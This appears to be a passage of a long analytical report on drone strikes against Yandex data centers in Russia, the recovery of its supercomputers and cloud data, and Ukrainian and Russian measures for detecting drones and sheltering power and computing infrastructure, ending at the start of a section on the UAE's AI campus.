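The best warning that Kaluga and Vladimir got was the strike on Sasovo, which came one day before the strike on Kaluga and three days before the one on Vladimir. After the second strike, Yandex arranged for three competitors to speed up the transfer of its cloud customers, according to The Insider (2026). One of the three was VK's cloud business. Customers who moved there were still with a targeted company, since drones attacked a VK data center on October 18.

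### Why the air defenses did not stop the drones

Nobody has fully explained in public why air defenses near the sites failed. Soon after the strikes, Hürriyet Daily News wrote that the reason was unclear. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the paper that Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover such a big country. Anton Averyanov, who heads the IT group ST IT, made the same point in Kommersant's *Дата-центры переводят в защищенный режим* (2026), saying that Russia has about 250 data centers and asking how many of them the Defense Ministry could protect, and how quickly.

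Russia's Defense Ministry said that it shot down 479 drones over 16 regions, Crimea and the Black Sea on the night of the Vladimir strike. Like the UAE's later totals, this figure leaves out the drones that got through, so it does not show how well the defenses worked. If they stopped 95 percent of the drones, about 504 flew and 25 got through. If they stopped 90 percent, about 532 flew and 53 got through. Either number would have been enough to put a data center out of action.

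Scarcity may not be the whole explanation. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that the strikes around St. Petersburg on October 18 exposed problems with command and control as well as gaps in air defense, according to OBOZ.UA's *У Нижньогородській області атаковано центр обробки даних податкової служби* (2026). If that is right, more launchers alone would not solve the problem. The institute was judging from outside, though, and the Russian military holds the evidence that could decide between the two explanations (radar records and the orders given that night).

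It is also unclear who was supposed to defend the sites. Denis Kuskov, who heads the analysis firm TelecomDaily, told MK that the state should require owners to install protection, at least nets. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan replied, in effect, that defense against missiles and drones is the state's job and that the August decree had shifted it onto business. Owners can put up nets, but they do not run the national radar network or the interceptors. Kommersant describes the physical protection requirements as vague and reports that each operator does what it understands and can afford.

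Yandex reported no injuries at its three sites. As in the Gulf, it is not publicly known whether the staff had any tactical warning. Long-range drones spend hours in the air, so the Russian armed forces may well have been tracking some of these long before they arrived. With an alarm at that stage, engineers could have moved traffic elsewhere and saved the latest state of any training run.

### The three supercomputers

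Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, stood in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, stood in Vladimir. In a standard test they reached 21.5, 12.8 and 16.0 petaflops respectively (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). A source told Kommersant that together they make up 73 percent of the computing power of all Russian supercomputers, presumably counting only those in public rankings.

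Yandex's supercomputers are old and small by world standards. They use Nvidia's A100 chips, and Chervonenkis fell from 19th in the world in November 2021 to 101st by June 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). But under sanctions, Russian companies cannot easily replace even old chips.

For more than two weeks, nobody outside Yandex knew what condition the machines were in, and estimates were pessimistic. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), the outlet T-invariant concluded that soot had entered the servers and caused short circuits, that cleaning could take up to half a year, and that replacing damaged chips would take years. Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, said the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race".

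In late October, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged, that it had already moved them to new locations, and that they would keep training language models, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. Yandex did not say when they would restart.

The confirmed harm is therefore that two sites with AI supercomputers stopped completely and that the machines were still out of service at least two weeks later. The claim that the machines are undamaged comes from Yandex, which had just lost three sites and needed to reassure investors and customers. But T-invariant published its estimate before Yandex had said anything about the machines' condition. A new benchmark result from the new locations would largely settle whether the machines were damaged.

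Kommersant's source put the cost of restoring the supercomputers at "several hundred billion rubles". At the mid-October exchange rate, 300 billion rubles is about $3.6 billion. In 2021, the computer scientist Sergei Abramov estimated that Chervonenkis might have cost $7–10 million, according to Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021). Scaling his estimate by performance gives $16–23 million for all three machines. The average server in Russia now costs four to five times as much as it did then, which raises the total to roughly $65–120 million. By this estimate, the source's figure is at least 30 times too high, unless it covers much more than the three machines or Abramov's estimate was far too low.

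The loss of data centers may also slow training indirectly. A Yandex executive told Forbes in September that an automatic system lends idle servers to model training at night, when users send fewer requests. If fewer data centers have to serve the same users, fewer servers will be idle. Yandex has not said whether this happened in October, but any company that trains on spare serving capacity runs this risk.

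### Recovery of data and equipment

On October 11, after the third strike, Yandex put its cloud platform into emergency mode, called the remaining configuration unstable and advised customers to use other recovery plans if they had any. Taxis, food delivery, and car and scooter rentals were back by October 19, and the main payment functions by the end of the month, according to Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*.

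Yandex said in November that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data but could not recover the other 2.84 percent, because the equipment was critically damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, the company told Vedomosti (*«Яндекс» раскрыл, сколько клиентских данных потеряно из-за атак на дата-центры*, 2026).

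TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) takes the 97.16 percent as a share of the data that the strikes affected, but Yandex's own wording could also mean a share of all customer data in the cloud. On the second reading, the damaged sites lost a larger share of their data than the figure suggests. If they held 40 percent of all customer data, for example, 7.1 percent of what they held is gone. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in the middle of the year, and the company has not said how many of them lost data.

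Even so, Yandex recovered far more than Amazon did in Bahrain, where customers lost everything they had stored only in that region. This may be partly because many of the Yandex servers survived and lacked only power, cooling or a usable building.

Yandex now turns on backups by default for every new virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents), whereas before October customers had to turn them on themselves. Customers can still turn them off. Yandex could have made this change at any time during the six weeks of strategic warning, which would have protected at least the machines created afterward. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company also opened another availability zone at an undisclosed location, with a limited range of services at first. Right after the second strike, Yandex had added a clause to its user agreement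 that excludes liability for outages caused by drones and shelling, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*.

Equipment takes longer to restore than services. Most of the estimates below come from Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm Kama Flow, who spoke to Kommersant. The server estimate comes from an unnamed IT industry source cited by The Insider.

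| What the owner has lost | Estimated time to replace it |
|---|---|
| Power and cooling equipment | 2 to 6 months |
| Servers in large numbers | up to 6 months |
| The building | about 18 months |
| A supercomputer, under sanctions | up to 2 years |

An owner can order all of these at once, so restoring the site takes as long as the slowest item. If the chips survive, the owner can move them to any hall with enough power and cooling instead of waiting for the building to be repaired. Yandex moved its supercomputers within about three weeks. Keeping fire, smoke and water away from the chips may therefore save more time than protecting the building's structure.

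Free data halls are scarce, however. Before the strikes, Russian customers already wanted 150 to 200 MW more than the market could offer. The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 MW, though the loss was smaller because only part of the Kaluga site stopped. Market participants thought it nearly impossible to buy servers in large quantities before the end of 2026.

### The digital ministry's guidelines

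On October 25, Kommersant reported that a task force of Russia's digital ministry had approved recommendations for protecting data centers against drones. They apply to existing and planned sites and to those under construction, whoever owns them. The task force sorts sites into three classes by the consequence of losing them, as Kommersant's *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА для участников рынка ЦОДов* describes:

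- K1 covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more.
- K2 covers sites that support economically or socially important systems of a region or an industry, where the disruption could last four hours or more.
- K3 covers corporate data centers whose loss would badly hurt individual organizations but have no large-scale effect on the state.

New class K1 facilities should preferably go underground or into bunkers, while K2 facilities may use solid buildings above ground and ordinary buildings are enough for K3. Planners should also consider the distance to the national border, airfields, fuel and energy plants and major transport hubs, according to *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). Neighbors matter too, as at Sasovo, which is on the grounds of a defense supplier.

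Owners of existing sites cannot choose a new location, so the advice to them is to make the buildings harder to see from the air and to add layers of protection, such as reinforced structures, nets, jamming and other counter-drone systems. The structures should shield the cooling and power supply, as well as the server halls, from blast and fragments. Operators should also duplicate critical services.

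The ministry also wants a single coordination center that connects operators with the Defense Ministry, the Emergencies Ministry, the National Guard and the emergency services. This could improve tactical warning the most of any measure, since it could relay an alarm from military radar to a control room, but how much it helps will depend on how quickly the alarm gets there.

The classes measure how soon and how widely people would feel a loss, but not how long the owner would need to replace what was destroyed. By these definitions, a cluster that only trains AI models would probably be K3, because no ministry needs a training run to keep working. Yet its chips may take two years to replace, longer than anything else on the site. A scheme meant to protect AI development would need replacement time as a second criterion.

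A presidential decree of November 2 requires private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their space and power, which they may keep renting out but must free within a day if a government commission demands it, according to Kommersant's *ЦОДы в доле* (2026). Commercial data centers should reach about 1.1 GW at the end of 2026, so their reserve would be about 110 MW, nearly the capacity of the three Yandex sites. The decree also covers corporate data centers, which make up a larger part of the industry.

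Sources disagree on whether this capacity exists. One told Kommersant that commercial data centers are almost completely full, while the head of a storage industry group said in Kommersant's *ЦОДы ищут бункер* that about 30 percent of their capacity stands idle as a reserve. About 70 percent of commercial capacity is in and around Moscow and St. Petersburg, so much of any reserve would face the same drones as the sites it is meant to replace. The decree allows temporary use of computing power abroad, but only with the consent of the FSB, the security service.

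### The cost of protection and the 87 percent claim

Chustuzian estimates that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a facility. Market participants expect customer prices to rise by about 10 percent, before inflation. Klerk.ru's *Для российских ЦОДов определили правила защиты от беспилотников* merges the two figures into a single range, although they measure different things. Neither figure can include a bunker for a K1 site, since Kommersant's sources expect an underground data center to cost about 40 percent more than one on the surface.

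Chustuzian compared his 5 to 10 percent with the "loss of 87%" of a facility's value and months of downtime. SIA.ru's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* (2026) quotes him but gives no calculation for the 87 percent. In English, Cybernews attributed the figure to "experts" who warn that a major outage could destroy 87 percent of a facility's value, although it came from one investor who was talking about destruction. An outage alone destroys no machines, and a site that loses power for a day is worth about as much afterward.

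His other figures do not produce 87 percent either. He puts a modern 20 MW data center at about 12 billion rubles without servers and says that the servers cost more than that, which makes them more than half of the total. To reach 87 percent, they would have to cost about 80 billion rubles, nearly seven times as much as everything else. This is conceivable for a hall packed with AI chips, but the budget of Sberbank's site, 122 billion rubles for 82 MW, doesn't allow for that share. At Chustuzian's rate, the building and engineering would take about 49 billion, which leaves at most 60 percent for servers, if the budget includes them at all.

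The recorded damage also falls well short of total loss. In the worst-hit Amazon building that the leaked document describes, the strike put only 14 racks out of service. At Kaluga, drones disabled several modules, but the rest of the site kept working. Yandex says its supercomputers survived. A fire that burned through every hall might well destroy 87 percent of a facility's value, but nothing published supports treating that as the normal result of a strike.

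The more of a facility's value a successful attack would destroy, the better an investment protection appears to be. Suppose the measures cost 7.5 percent of that value. If an attack would destroy 87 percent, the measures must lower the chance of a successful attack over the facility's life by about 9 percentage points to pay for themselves. If it would destroy 30 percent, they must lower that chance by 25 points.

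Downtime strengthens the case for protection. Kommersant cites an estimate by the trade publication ComNews that a complete outage at Yandex would cost about 4 billion rubles a day. This is an upper bound, since it is close to the company's entire daily revenue, and Yandex's services were only partly unavailable in October. Chustuzian estimates that the building and engineering for a site the size of the Vladimir data center cost 20 to 35 billion rubles. Ten percent of that is 2 to 3.5 billion rubles, less than the estimated cost of one day of complete outage.

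Owners can also compare the cost of protection with what it would save them on insurance. If the new rates are annual and last for ten years, an owner who pays 5 percent will spend half of the insured sum on premiums. Insurers say they may consider nets, shielding and jamming when setting rates. A discount from 5 to 4 percent would save the owner 10 percent of the insured sum over the decade, enough to cover even the upper estimate for the protective measures. An owner who pays 1 percent would save that much only if the insurer waived the whole premium.

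## How Ukraine detects drones and shields its power grid

Ukraine's record is the best evidence on which measures protect fixed civilian sites from drones, because no other country has defended such sites for as long. Russia began its mass attacks on Ukrainian substations in October 2022, so grid operators there have had four years to prepare for long-range drones, compared with a few weeks for Russian data center owners.

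The main threat is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that carries an explosive charge over hundreds of kilometers. Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran, and the newer ones have jet engines. In Business Censor's *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the state grid company Ukrenergo, recalls that Russia launched about 400 Shaheds at energy sites in the whole 2022–23 heating season. Three years later, he says, it was launching 400 in a single night.

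### Why radar misses low drones

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the earth's surface curves away beneath them. From a height h, the horizon is √(2Rh) away, where R is the earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using a radius one-third larger than the real one. With the antenna's height h₁ and the drone's height h₂ in meters, the greatest possible detection distance in kilometers is then

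d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

For an antenna 10 meters up and a drone at 20 meters, d = 4.12 × (3.16 + 4.47), or about 31 km. At 50 meters per second, the drone covers that distance in about ten and a half minutes. If it flew at 2,000 meters, the same radar could detect it from nearly 200 km away. Raising the antenna from 10 to 40 meters adds only 13 km, because the distance grows with the square root of the height.

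Hills, trees and buildings shorten the range further, as Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá. Zvook hledá jejich zvukovou stopu pomocí mikrofonů* explains. On perfectly flat ground, covering all of Ukraine against drones flying at 20 meters would take about 200 such radars, even if their coverage circles fitted together without overlapping. A radar also gives away its position whenever it transmits, and Russia destroyed many of Ukraine's radars early in the war.

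### Acoustic sensors

A Shahed's engine is loud, and a microphone can pick it up without transmitting anything. Ukraine has two networks of these microphones. Zvook, the smaller, covers about 5 percent of the country, near the borders where drones enter. The American general James Hecker reported in July 2024 that the larger, Sky Fortress, had 9,500 sensors, according to Aviation Week's *Ukraine Achieving Low-Cost Kills Against Russia's Attack Drones*. UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* gives a figure of about 14,000 for 2025.

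A Zvook station consists of directional microphones and a small weatherproof computer on a telecom tower, a roof or a hill. Its software, trained on hundreds of thousands of recordings, distinguishes the sound of a drone or missile engine from traffic, wind, barking dogs and farm machinery. One station can detect a nearby drone, but locating it takes several. Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so if one station picks up the engine three seconds before another, the drone is about 1 km closer to the first. This places it on a curve between the two stations. A third station provides a second curve, and the drone is where the curves cross. Later readings show its course and speed.

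Sound travels slowly enough to shorten the warning a single acoustic sensor can give. The manufacturer of FENEK, another Ukrainian acoustic system, claims a range of 3 km for a Shahed and 5 km for a cruise missile. Фокус's *Появился обновленный комплекс FENEK, который "слышит" крылатые ракеты* puts the flight times over these distances at about a minute for the Shahed and 20 seconds for the missile. The actual warning is shorter because the weapon keeps flying while its sound travels to the microphone. The Shahed's sound takes about 9 seconds to cover 3 km, which leaves about 51 seconds of warning. The missile's sound takes about 15 seconds to cover 5 km, which leaves about 5 seconds. Acoustic sensors are therefore useful for warning mainly when they are placed far out along the weapon's route. Wind and other weather also affect how well they work.

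Each Sky Fortress unit costs about $400 to $1,000, so the hardware for 14,000 units costs about $5.6 million to $14 million. Hecker said in 2024 that the whole network cost less than two Patriot missiles. NATO official Tom Goffus gave a higher ceiling of 50 million euros in Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*. His figure may also include communications, software and upkeep.

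Goffus also said that the sensors cover the entire country up to an altitude of 1,000 meters. If they had the same 3 km range as FENEK, 14,000 of them could cover at most two-thirds of Ukraine, even without the overlap that triangulation requires, so either their range is longer or the coverage has gaps. The developers say there are gaps, which they plan to close with 15,000 newer sensors paid for by NATO.

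The best-known result is an attack in which Ukraine intercepted 80 of 84 drones with the network's help. This is a military claim about one attack, and nobody has published how many of those drones crews would have stopped without the sensors. A more informative figure comes from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, which reports without naming a source that about 20 percent of the targets entering Ukrainian airspace are tracked only by acoustic sensors. The outlet also says Russian attempts to alter the drones' sound lowered the system's accuracy by only 3 percent.

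Romania has tested Sky Fortress, and Lithuania began deploying a pilot version in October, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026). NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026), a lessons-learned paper, encourages allies to adopt acoustic sensors and test them often in live-fire exercises.

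### From the sensor to the gun crew

The network combines the acoustic data with radar tracks and sends the result to tablets carried by mobile fire groups. A typical group has a pickup truck with a heavy machine gun or an anti-aircraft gun, and some also have shoulder-fired missiles. The crew can see where a drone is heading, drive to a place on its path and wait. According to Hecker, crews can learn to shoot drones down with as little as six hours of training.

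The early warning matters because a machine gun has a short range. Suppose it can hit a drone within 1.5 km. A drone flying directly over the crew at 50 meters per second is in range for 60 seconds, but one passing 2 km to the side is never in range. If the network first detects a drone 200 km away, the crew has more than an hour at that speed to get into position.

This defense works less well against jet-powered drones. At 150 meters per second, a drone would be in range for only 20 seconds, and the hour of warning would shrink to 22 minutes.

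Jet-powered drones cause even more trouble for interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that a pilot steers into the attacking drone or detonates beside it. An interceptor flying at 80 meters per second takes 100 seconds to catch a Shahed that is 3 km ahead and flying at 50 meters per second. It can't catch a faster drone from behind, so the crew has to launch from ahead of the drone and gets one short chance to hit it. Crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Ukraine is testing faster interceptors, and the General Staff says some have already shot down dozens of jet drones.

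In the meantime, fighter jets do much of this work, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Ukraine also has larger, radar-aimed guns, such as the German Gepard and Skynex.

### What the interception figures show

The figures below are claims by the Ukrainian General Staff. UA.News reported the October figures in *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and the November figures in *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

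| Period in 2026 | Propeller drones | Jet-powered drones | All drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average, reported in October | not given | nearly 60% (Geran-4 only) | not given |
| October | 89% | 66% | 75% (4,859 of 6,473) |
| November 22–28 | 91% (including decoys) | 77.4% (871 of 1,126) | about 83% (nearly 1,600 of more than 1,900) |

The October and November totals are not directly comparable because the November count includes Gerbera and Parody drones, some of them cheap decoys, while the October count covers only Shahed types. The rates for jet drones are easier to compare and suggest an improvement, although it may not last beyond one good week.

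Jet drones made up almost 60 percent of the launches in the November week but nearly 80 percent of the drones that the defenders did not stop (255 of roughly 325). Ukraine had earlier stopped about 95 percent of ordinary Shaheds. Russia's switch to faster drones has therefore undone part of what Ukraine had gained with guns and cheap interceptors.

An interception rate is also a poor measure of damage. On the night of November 2, Russia launched 193 drones and Ukraine reported stopping 154. Not all of the other 39 hit something, but the Air Force recorded strikes at 26 locations.

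### Cost and stocks

The price of one shot understates the cost of stopping a drone, because some shots miss:

cost per interception = cost per shot ÷ chance of success

UNITED24 Media compares $6 million missiles with $30,000 drones. If such a missile succeeds nine times in ten, each interception costs about $6.7 million, more than 200 times the price of the attacking drone. If a hypothetical interceptor drone cost $5,000 and succeeded once in three attempts, each interception would cost $15,000, half the price of the attacking drone. The General Staff does not separate its results by weapon, so its totals cannot show how often interceptor drones or gun crews succeed.

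A large transformer costs far more than a drone and can take most of a year to replace, so it may be worth firing a $6 million missile at a much cheaper drone to save one. But firing a $4 million missile at each of October's 6,473 drones would have cost about $26 billion and required far more Patriot missiles than the world's factories make in a year.

In November, Zelensky said Ukraine was severely short of Patriot interceptors, which it needs above all against ballistic missiles, and complained that the United States was giving the Middle East priority. The Gulf states and Ukraine draw on the same production, so a long war in one region can weaken defenses in the other.

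More money would not remove every obstacle to interception either. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says in UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* that fog makes interception harder. Intense attacks do too, because a crew can engage only one drone at a time.

### Jamming

Long-range drones rely heavily on satellite navigation. The signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive very weak, so a ground transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or send false ones that lead the drone off course (spoofing). When a pilot steers a drone by radio, a jammer can try to break that connection instead. Jammers use no ammunition, which is a great advantage in a long war.

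They do not stop every drone. Some drones have antennas that filter out interference, or motion sensors that estimate the drone's position without an outside signal. Others compare a camera image of the ground with a stored map. A pilot can also control a drone through a fiber-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. Even when jamming works, the drone still comes down somewhere with its explosives.

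Target size also matters. A drone with a navigation error of 100 meters will usually miss a transformer 10 meters long but may still hit a data hall 300 meters long.

Ukrenergo spent 409 million hryvnias, about $10 million, on jamming equipment for key sites in 2024. By the end of that year, only 10 of its 22 priority sites were fully equipped, according to Business Censor's summary of a parliamentary commission's report. The General Staff counts jammed drones together with those shot down, so its figures do not show how much the jammers contribute.

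### Three grades of protection

When air defenses stop 77.4 percent of jet drones, at least one drone in a group of five gets through about 72 percent of the time. Substations therefore also need protection against the drones that get through.

Before the war, Ukraine's substations stood in the open behind see-through fences, like those in the rest of Europe. Their most important parts are autotransformers, which change electricity from one high voltage to another. The oil inside them catches fire at once when a drone hits. In summer 2023, after the first winter of attacks, the government defined three levels of protection and divided the work between Ukrenergo, which took 63 substations, and the state's Restoration Agency, which took 22.

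| Level | Construction | Meant to withstand | Restoration Agency's average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stone or sand) | Fragments from a nearby explosion | not published |
| II | Reinforced concrete around each autotransformer | Direct drone hits and missile fragments | about 0.9 billion hryvnias ($20 million) |
| III | Large permanent structures, partly or wholly underground | A direct hit by a single missile | about 4.5 billion hryvnias ($100 million) |

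Each average is the contract total for that level divided by its 22 contracts, and one contract can cover several transformers. The dollar amounts assume 44 hryvnias to the dollar.

Level I was the quickest to build. Ukrenergo's head, Vitalii Zaichenko, explains in LB.ua's *Європейці взагалі не розуміють як ми справляємося* (2026) that it worked in the first years, when missiles often landed somewhere on the grounds and did their damage with fragments. It failed once drones began to hit the transformers directly. Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that level I was complete at all priority sites, according to Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites*.

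Ukrenergo began building level II shelters in the second half of 2023 and took until late 2025 to cover about half of its transformers. Part of the delay came from disagreements with the State Emergency Service over requirements, which the two did not settle until August 2024. The shelters cost Ukrenergo an average of 120 million hryvnias (about $2.7 million) per transformer. Shmyhal gave parliament a similar figure of less than $3 million, which he said was roughly the price of one Patriot missile, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. UNITED24 Media puts the missile's price at $4 million to $10 million, so a shelter may be cheaper by comparison than he suggested. Unlike a missile, which can be used only once, a shelter can also survive many attacks.

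Level III structures were so expensive that work at most sites stopped in summer 2024, and foreign donors did not want to pay for an untested design. By October 2025, none was complete, so none yet protected anything. According to its own figures, the Restoration Agency spent at least 16 billion of its 27.8 billion hryvnias on level III, or more than half, not counting that level's share in 2024.

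Ukraine was able to bury something smaller, the building that houses a substation's relay panels. Every substation has these panels, which detect faults and operate the switches, and it cannot run without them. In February, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reported that Ukrenergo had put one substation in an underground bunker, but Zaichenko's later account in LB.ua describes only a buried relay building. According to Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament from the governing party who sits on its energy committee, there were three buried relay buildings by November.

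Ukraine is now also adding lighter layers, including nets against small drones that a pilot steers by video, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine expects energy strikes, but not a complete internet outage*. A net can entangle such a drone or set off its charge at a distance, but it has little chance of stopping a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kg. Against Shaheds, Telegraf's *Есть несколько шагов* (2026) describes the next step after the concrete as a screen that makes the drone explode before it reaches the shelter. Blast pressure falls steeply with distance, so even a small gap between the screen and the concrete reduces the load on the concrete.

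### How the shelters held up

By October 2025, Ukraine had 69 autotransformers connected inside level II shelters. The parliamentary commission recorded only one case in which a missile broke through such a shelter and destroyed the transformer. Ukraine lost several other transformers in the second half of 2024 at sites where the concrete was unfinished. According to Zaichenko, one shelter site withstood more than 20 drone hits.

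This is good evidence that level II works against drones, though it comes mostly from the organizations that built the shelters. It would be stronger if it included how many shelters Russia hit. Hryhorii Plachkov, a former head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, warned in NV's *Russia aims to cut consumers off from nuclear plants by striking substations* (2026) that even concrete may not withstand systematic attacks.

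A substation needs more than a surviving transformer to keep running. A large substation can cover dozens of hectares, and the switches and measuring equipment outside the shelters remain exposed. Zaichenko says recent missile and drone attacks damaged much of this equipment, and he credits a large stock of spare parts with getting the grid working again quickly. Equipment for the highest voltage, 750 kilovolts, takes 8 to 10 months to manufacture, so Ukrenergo has to order it long before it knows what Russia will destroy.

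If a concrete shelter saves the transformer, which is hard to replace, the crew can repair the rest with spare parts from stock. Shmyhal claims in Texty.org.ua's *Шмигаль попередив про складну зиму* (2026) that repairs at protected sites now take a week instead of months, even after ballistic missile hits. He didn't list the sites, but his claim is consistent with what Zaichenko says about the spare parts.

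Even so, Ukraine entered its fifth winter of attacks on the grid with long power cuts. Nahorniak says the country could generate enough electricity in November, but damage to the substations that deliver it caused the cuts. He says Russian drones now target transformers that have only gabions around them. If he is right, the concrete has protected the transformers inside it, but Russia has shifted some of its attacks to transformers without it.

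### Audits and disputed counts

The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state auditor, examined the Restoration Agency's work in 2023 and 2024. According to the audit's published conclusions, *Реалізація експериментального проекту із захисту критичної інфраструктури паливно-енергетичного сектору* (2025), the anti-drone structures were on average less than three-quarters complete and the anti-missile structures less than a quarter complete. The agency had started without defining what the project had to achieve or what money, people and materials it needed.

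Lack of money was only part of the problem. The agency received almost 30 billion hryvnias in those two years but used 18.7 billion, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine’s energy facilities is incomplete* (2025). It awarded contracts without open bidding to companies that often had no experience with this kind of work.

The auditors also found inflated prices, but the corrections they obtained during the audit came to only about 30 million hryvnias, less than 0.2 percent of the money used. But the parliamentary commission concluded that the agency's prices were three to four times the market level, while Ukrenergo's were close to it. If that is right, the same money could have paid for three or four times as many shelters. By mid-2026, the agency and its regional offices had carried out four of the auditors' recommendations and started on six others, according to the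 Accounting Chamber's follow-up notice (2026).

Anti-corruption investigators have separately released recordings in which, they say, officials and middlemen discuss kickbacks on shelters at nuclear power plants. The speakers consider raising the kickbacks from 10 to 15 percent, and at one point decide to wait a month for a more lucrative contract. If the investigators are right about the recordings, corruption delayed the program as well as costing it money.

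Regional power companies could not legally spend customers' money on shelters because the regulator, which sets their tariffs, had allowed nothing for protection. The government allocated 5.2 billion hryvnias for more than 100 of their sites, but not until October 2025.

Accounts conflict on how much Ukraine has now protected. Shmyhal told parliament that almost all substations had level II protection. In October 2026, he reported that work was complete at nearly 120 of 170 sites, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations*. A month later, Nahorniak said in Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) that only a third of Ukrenergo's large transformers were under concrete.

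The figures may differ partly because some count substations and others count transformers. A substation with one of its three transformers sheltered is "protected" in the first count but only one-third protected in the second. Nahorniak speaks of 84 substations with two, three or more transformers each. If the average is 2.5, the total is 210, and the 69 transformers sheltered as of October 2025 are almost exactly a third. But builders were then working on shelters for another 50, which would bring the share to 57 percent when finished. Either much of that work is still incomplete or Nahorniak was using an old figure.

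### What a data center can copy

A data center's own substation contains the same kind of equipment as Ukrenergo's, so level II shelters should work there with few changes. At Ukrenergo's average price, shelters for eight large transformers would cost about $22 million, a small sum for a site worth billions. The data center's owner can also bury the relay building and keep spare switches and transformers. If a utility owns the substation, however, the data center's owner may face the same obstacle as Ukraine's regional companies in getting permission for someone to pay for the work.

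Early warning is harder for an owner to copy because a national sensor network needs thousands of sites and a link to the armed forces. Ukraine lets companies that run critical infrastructure take part in air defense, and Shmyhal says the project works well, but companies need the state's permission to take part.

Data halls are much harder to shelter than transformers. Suppose a level II shelter covers 400 square meters and a data hall 30,000. At the same price per square meter, concrete over the hall would cost about $200 million. The owner of a hall full of AI chips might be able to afford that, but the existing building could not carry the weight. Half a meter of concrete weighs about 1,200 kg per square meter, several times the snow load most roofs are designed for. The new roof would need its own columns and foundations, which are difficult to add around a hall in operation. Designers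 of a new building can include them from the start.

Ukraine did not try to enclose its large power plants either. Serhii Sukhomlyn, the head of the Restoration Agency, estimated that a sarcophagus for one thermal plant would take about five years and tens of billions of hryvnias. His agency instead protects selected parts of a plant so that it can keep running at reduced output. A data center owner could likewise protect the electrical rooms, the network equipment and some of the cooling, which would preserve part of the site's capacity at a fraction of the cost of enclosing the whole site.

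Heat is the biggest difference between a transformer and a data hall. A large transformer loses less than 1 percent of the power that passes through it as heat, while a data hall turns nearly all of its power into heat. Suppose each handles 200 megawatts and the transformer loses 0.5 percent. The transformer has to get rid of 1 megawatt and the hall 200. If outside air carries the heat away and warms by 10 degrees Celsius on the way, the flow it takes is

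air flow = heat ÷ (12,000 joules per cubic meter)

The transformer needs about 83 cubic meters of air per second, which can pass through 28 square meters of openings at 3 meters per second. A concrete shelter can have openings of that size, with a second wall in front of them to catch fragments. The hall needs about 17,000 cubic meters per second, which at the same speed takes more than 5,500 square meters of openings, close to the area of a soccer field. Cooling towers need less air, but they also have to stand in the open.

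The chillers or cooling towers will therefore remain exposed, whatever the owner builds over the chips. Walls between them can keep one explosion from destroying the whole row, as long as hot air can still escape without flowing back into the intakes. Nets are easier to add because they let most of the air through, but they help mainly against small drones. Russia's new guidelines for data centers recommend them. Separating the cooling equipment into several groups, each able to serve more than one hall, may protect cooling against a Shahed better than trying to armor all the equipment.

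A data hall that draws in outside air for cooling can take in soot from a fire elsewhere on the site, even if its roof is intact. Closing the intakes keeps the soot out but stops the cooling, so the operator has to shut down the chips within minutes. Halls with closed liquid cooling need much less outside air and can run longer with the intakes shut. Diesel generators can't run with their intakes shut because they need air to burn fuel.

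## The UAE's redesign of its AI campus

Thick roofs and separated cooling are easiest to include before a data center is built. The UAE can still plan for them because most of its largest AI project, the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, has not been built. The project became public during President Donald Trump's visit in 2025 and is led by G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. The original plan was for one site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) with data centers drawing up to 5 gigawatts, almost five times the capacity of today's largest AI site.

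### The first phase and Iran's threats

G42 is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. At full load, it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers used in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

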